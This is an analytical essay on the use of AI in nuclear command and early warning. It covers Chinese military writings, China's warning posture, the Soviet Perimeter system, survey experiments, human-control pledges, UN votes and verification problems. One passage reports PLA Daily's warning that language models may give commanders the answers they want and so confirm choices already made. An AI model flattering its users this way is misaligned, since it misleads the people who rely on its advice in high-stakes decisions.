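Chinese military journals discuss the obstacles quite openly. Bresnick (2024) examined 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and found 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

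Many of the Chinese experts' complaints concern data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some units record data on paper and seldom digitise it. Others pointed out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades, that exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, and that even real battle data would be hard to label because the enemy tries to deceive. They proposed learning from small samples, transferring lessons from similar problems and building human knowledge into the software.

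A lack of combat data probably matters more for drones than for nuclear warning, where every country lacks it. China may have a different disadvantage in nuclear warning, because its archive of launches seen from space is probably much shorter than the American one, which goes back to the 1970s. Cunningham (2019) found that China's early warning still depended on ground radars on its own territory, though the Pentagon now says that China has infrared warning satellites too.

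According to the articles, testing is also weak because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, experiments are expensive, and the PLA lacks common standards for judging the results. Some warn that AI whose reasoning nobody can explain would be risky in nuclear command or early warning.

Bresnick cautions that the writers may not know about secret projects and cannot criticise the PLA freely. To allow for this, the study treats recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. This may overstate the problems, since engineers also recommend improvements to good systems. The articles also predate the wide use of language models.

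Newer sources suggest that the doubts have continued. In a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Richter found Chinese experts worried about scarce nuclear training data, poisoned data and faked recordings of leaders, but quoted no official plans. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, argues that the technology hides uncertainty in every link of the chain of command instead of removing it. Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, says the PLA's own paper complained in May 2026 that some units lacked trust in their systems and stored new ones away like treasures instead of using them. It did not name the units or say how many there were.

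These doubts have not stopped the PLA from trying to buy AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied thousands of its public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that it wanted decision support and software for combining sensor data, among many other things. The requests don't show whether the PLA got these systems or whether they worked, and they are unlikely to cover the most sensitive nuclear projects.

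### Speed and false alarms in China's warning network

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it built its nuclear command to retaliate. A state that waits until the first warheads explode does not have to judge a warning within minutes. But according to the Pentagon, China now uses its radars and satellites so it can launch a counterstrike before an attack lands. Its officers would then have the same few minutes to judge a warning as American officers.

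Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably does not require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They point to Chinese research on using machine learning to combine many sensors' readings into a single assessment, which can hide what each sensor detected. This research is weak evidence for their judgment, because American software also merges satellite and radar data, yet the United States still requires confirmation from both. Richter and Tom also say it is hard to be confident about such a secret system.

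There is better evidence that Chinese planners value speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American analysts. In 2025, a director at a research academy of the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Putting the ability to launch ahead of safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use makes some sense for a state whose arsenal was long small enough for a first strike to destroy.

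Several Chinese teams have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and in 2021 a writer in PLA Daily cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate it. They expect China to rely on better technology to filter out false alarms, because political safeguards would cause delays. Such a filter would be as hard to test in China as in the United States.

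### How Party control works for and against automation

Cunningham writes that the first priority of Chinese nuclear command is strict control by the top leaders over alerting and using nuclear weapons. A machine that could launch by itself would weaken that control. The South China Morning Post reports that People's Liberation Army researchers gave an AI commander supreme authority in computer war games but kept it inside the laboratory. Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", authority over the actual armed forces belongs to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

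The same wish for control makes other kinds of automation attractive. According to Cunningham, an automated network already lets top leaders skip levels in the chain of command. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) links the military's growing use of AI to President Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers. In Lim's view, Xi does not fully trust the army's competence and hopes that machines will compensate. Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that the newspaper increasingly states that AI cannot replace commanders. The articles show what the Party wants officers to believe, but not how the software works. The purges have also left fewer experienced people on the Commission to question a warning.

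Political pressure can also distort the data, a risk the Royal Australian Air Force emphasises in its summary of Lim's article. If officers are afraid to report that missiles are out of order, a model trained on their reports will overestimate how many are ready, much as the RYaN programme collected the alarming signs that Moscow had asked for. Language models may also give users the answers they want. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned that such answers could confirm choices commanders had already made, according to the South China Morning Post.

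Bresnick suggests that centralised decision-making may also keep the PLA from making full use of AI decision support, perhaps because junior commanders cannot act on its advice. Party control should therefore encourage automation that gives leaders more information and faster communications, and discourage automation that decides for them, though it offers much less protection against software that misinforms them.

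### Perimeter, a system for retaliating without leaders

The Soviet Union went further than any other state is known to have gone in automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to ensure a response even if an attack killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz describe in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
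3. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter thus automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a person. It may still exist in some form.

Soviet engineers could build Perimeter without machine learning because its conditions were physical and could be written down as rules. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and raises the air pressure in ways that the Soviet Union had measured in hundreds of its own tests. The weakest rule was the one that checked for loss of contact with the government, since a computer cannot distinguish a broken link from a dead government. The conditions were also not independent. A single accidental explosion in Moscow could have set off the sensors and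 cut the link at the same time, leaving the officer in the bunker as the only check.

A learned system would add little to this design, because simple rules can already recognise an explosion. It might be more useful for recognising an attack before the first warhead landed, but that would bring back the problems of missing data and false alarms. It is much harder to judge from public sources whether Russia has the computers, specialists and approval procedures for such a system than whether China does.

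The more a state fears attack, the more Perimeter may look worth its risks. As an invented example, suppose a state expects one surprise attack in 1,000 years. It would fail to retaliate 30% of the time without automation and 5% of the time with it, but the automated system would also cause one mistaken launch in 1,000 years. On average, the system would enable 0.25 additional retaliations for each mistaken launch. If the state expected an attack every 100 years, it would enable 2.5. Retaliation saves nobody by itself, so the real benefit would lie in any attacks that the system deterred. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive for this reason. They note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build an equivalent.

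### Threats that a computer would carry out

Automation could also serve an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy the country making it. The strategist Thomas Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately gives up some control over the danger of war. A computer programmed to launch could make such a threat more believable because it would not reconsider.

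Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain with a scenario set in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Did it make them less willing to defy the threat? |
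|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes, with 20% strongly opposed to defying it instead of 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The second survey's milder wording no longer said that a computer instead of Putin would make the final decision. The politicians' answers only partly fit the theory, because they became more willing to back down but did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that automation gave them a better excuse for backing down. The sample was small, and each politician read both versions, so they may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

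In the first survey, people also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, by over 13 percentage points. A tester would normally treat a higher risk of accidents as a reason to reject the system. But for a state that wants to frighten its opponents, that risk may be part of the threat. This is the clearest reason one government might accept an unreliable system that another would refuse.

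But the scenario told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince its opponents that it was on, and it could bluff. Few leaders are likely to want to switch it on, because they would give up personal control over their country's survival.

### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

Britain and France have less need to make launch decisions quickly. Both keep missile submarines at sea that a first strike would probably miss, so neither has to launch on warning of an attack. Public sources reveal little about how either uses AI in nuclear command.

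India also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, with an exception for a major biological or chemical attack. Saalman (2026) reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that only a political council led by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Official Indian documents on military AI mostly discuss borders, terrorism and conventional war, and a long 2022 government list of defence AI projects does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman finds signs that AI is used to produce India's nuclear-capable missiles, but mostly academics and retired officers publicly debate its use in nuclear command. There is even less evidence about Pakistan.

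The short distance between India and Pakistan limits the benefit of faster analysis. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart, and a ballistic missile would cover that distance in six or seven minutes. In the earlier American example, the steps other than the decision took 12 minutes even with AI. On a similar timetable, neither country could launch before an attack landed unless a machine acted without waiting for national leaders. There is no public evidence that either country has built such a machine.

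### Pledges and votes

American officials gave up little when they promised to keep a human in the loop. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk that Pentagon staff found the proposal "weird" because they could not see why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge in 2022.

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not mention warning or planning. Pranay Vaddi, the former arms-control official, would not call it an agreement, because it is the same sentence in each government's account of a meeting. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step but describe overall progress as modest. Saalman notes that a year later a Chinese policy paper returned to older, vaguer wording about human control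 of "relevant weapons systems". China and India have also declined to endorse a 2024 declaration from an international summit on military AI that called for human control over nuclear use.

Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states with pledges, presumably by including looser statements than those of the United States, China, Britain and France.

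The wider United Nations membership has voted on the subject three times, first in the General Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*) and then twice in the full Assembly (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
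|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Russia, North Korea |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, North Korea, United States, Israel |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Russia, North Korea, United States, Israel, Britain, France |

Three states that had already pledged human control voted against the General Assembly's non-binding nuclear resolution, possibly because it demands human control and oversight of whole command and communications systems. Most of the pledges concern the decision to use the weapons. A government whose computers merge warning data automatically might make that narrower pledge but reject the resolution.

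Diplomacy achieved little more in 2026. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus. The conference therefore produced no agreed commitment on AI. On 4 December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

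### Why states cannot check each other's software

Past arms-control treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not whether the computer inside a command post advises an officer or acts alone. Engineers could switch the same computer between the two roles in minutes by changing its program.

If two states agreed to show each other their launch software, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the program they examined and compare it with that of the program in use. To do so, they would have to enter a command post, trust the equipment that read the file and return after every update. The host would be revealing its weaknesses to the enemy most likely to exploit them. If the program included a learned system, the inspectors could not tell from its weights how it would behave in a crisis. Nor could they know whether a second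 system existed elsewhere.

Hardware safeguards are easier to demonstrate than software ones. A state could show visitors that a launch requires two people to turn switches that no software can operate. That would be some evidence, at least at that site, that the state was keeping a promise of human control like the one Biden and Xi made, but it would reveal nothing about the software used to warn those two people of an attack.

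More modest talks might still correct honest misunderstandings, though they would not catch a government that lied. In a 2024 study, Bresnick proposes that the United States and China discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and standards for testing military AI. Saalman would start with the specific functions AI performs in each country, because public technical reports describe these more evenly than official policy does.

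### How fear of a rival weakens caution

Neither China nor the United States can see how far the other has progressed, so each tends to fear that the other is ahead. Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study believed that the United States led in military AI, while American defence officials and industry leaders worried that China would overtake them.

A state's guess about what its rival is doing can determine whether it rushes AI into service. Suppose that rushing causes the state 4 units of harm through accidents, whatever its rival does, while waiting causes none if the rival also waits and 10 if the rival rushes. Waiting is then better if the state puts the chance that its rival is rushing below 40%. Even a false rumour that raised its estimate from 30% to 50% would lead it to rush.

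Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing warning that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. But rivals can respond without copying each other. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, Chinese analysts see American AI in nuclear command as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and expect China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at getting through defences. Forces that are harder to destroy would reduce the need for a quick decision.

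There is less evidence of a race to put AI into nuclear command itself, which Scharre and Depp considered a low priority at the Pentagon. Each state also benefits when its rival's warning system works well, because a false alarm in Beijing could lead China to launch missiles at the United States. American officials could explain to their Chinese counterparts how officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 without revealing anything about current American software.
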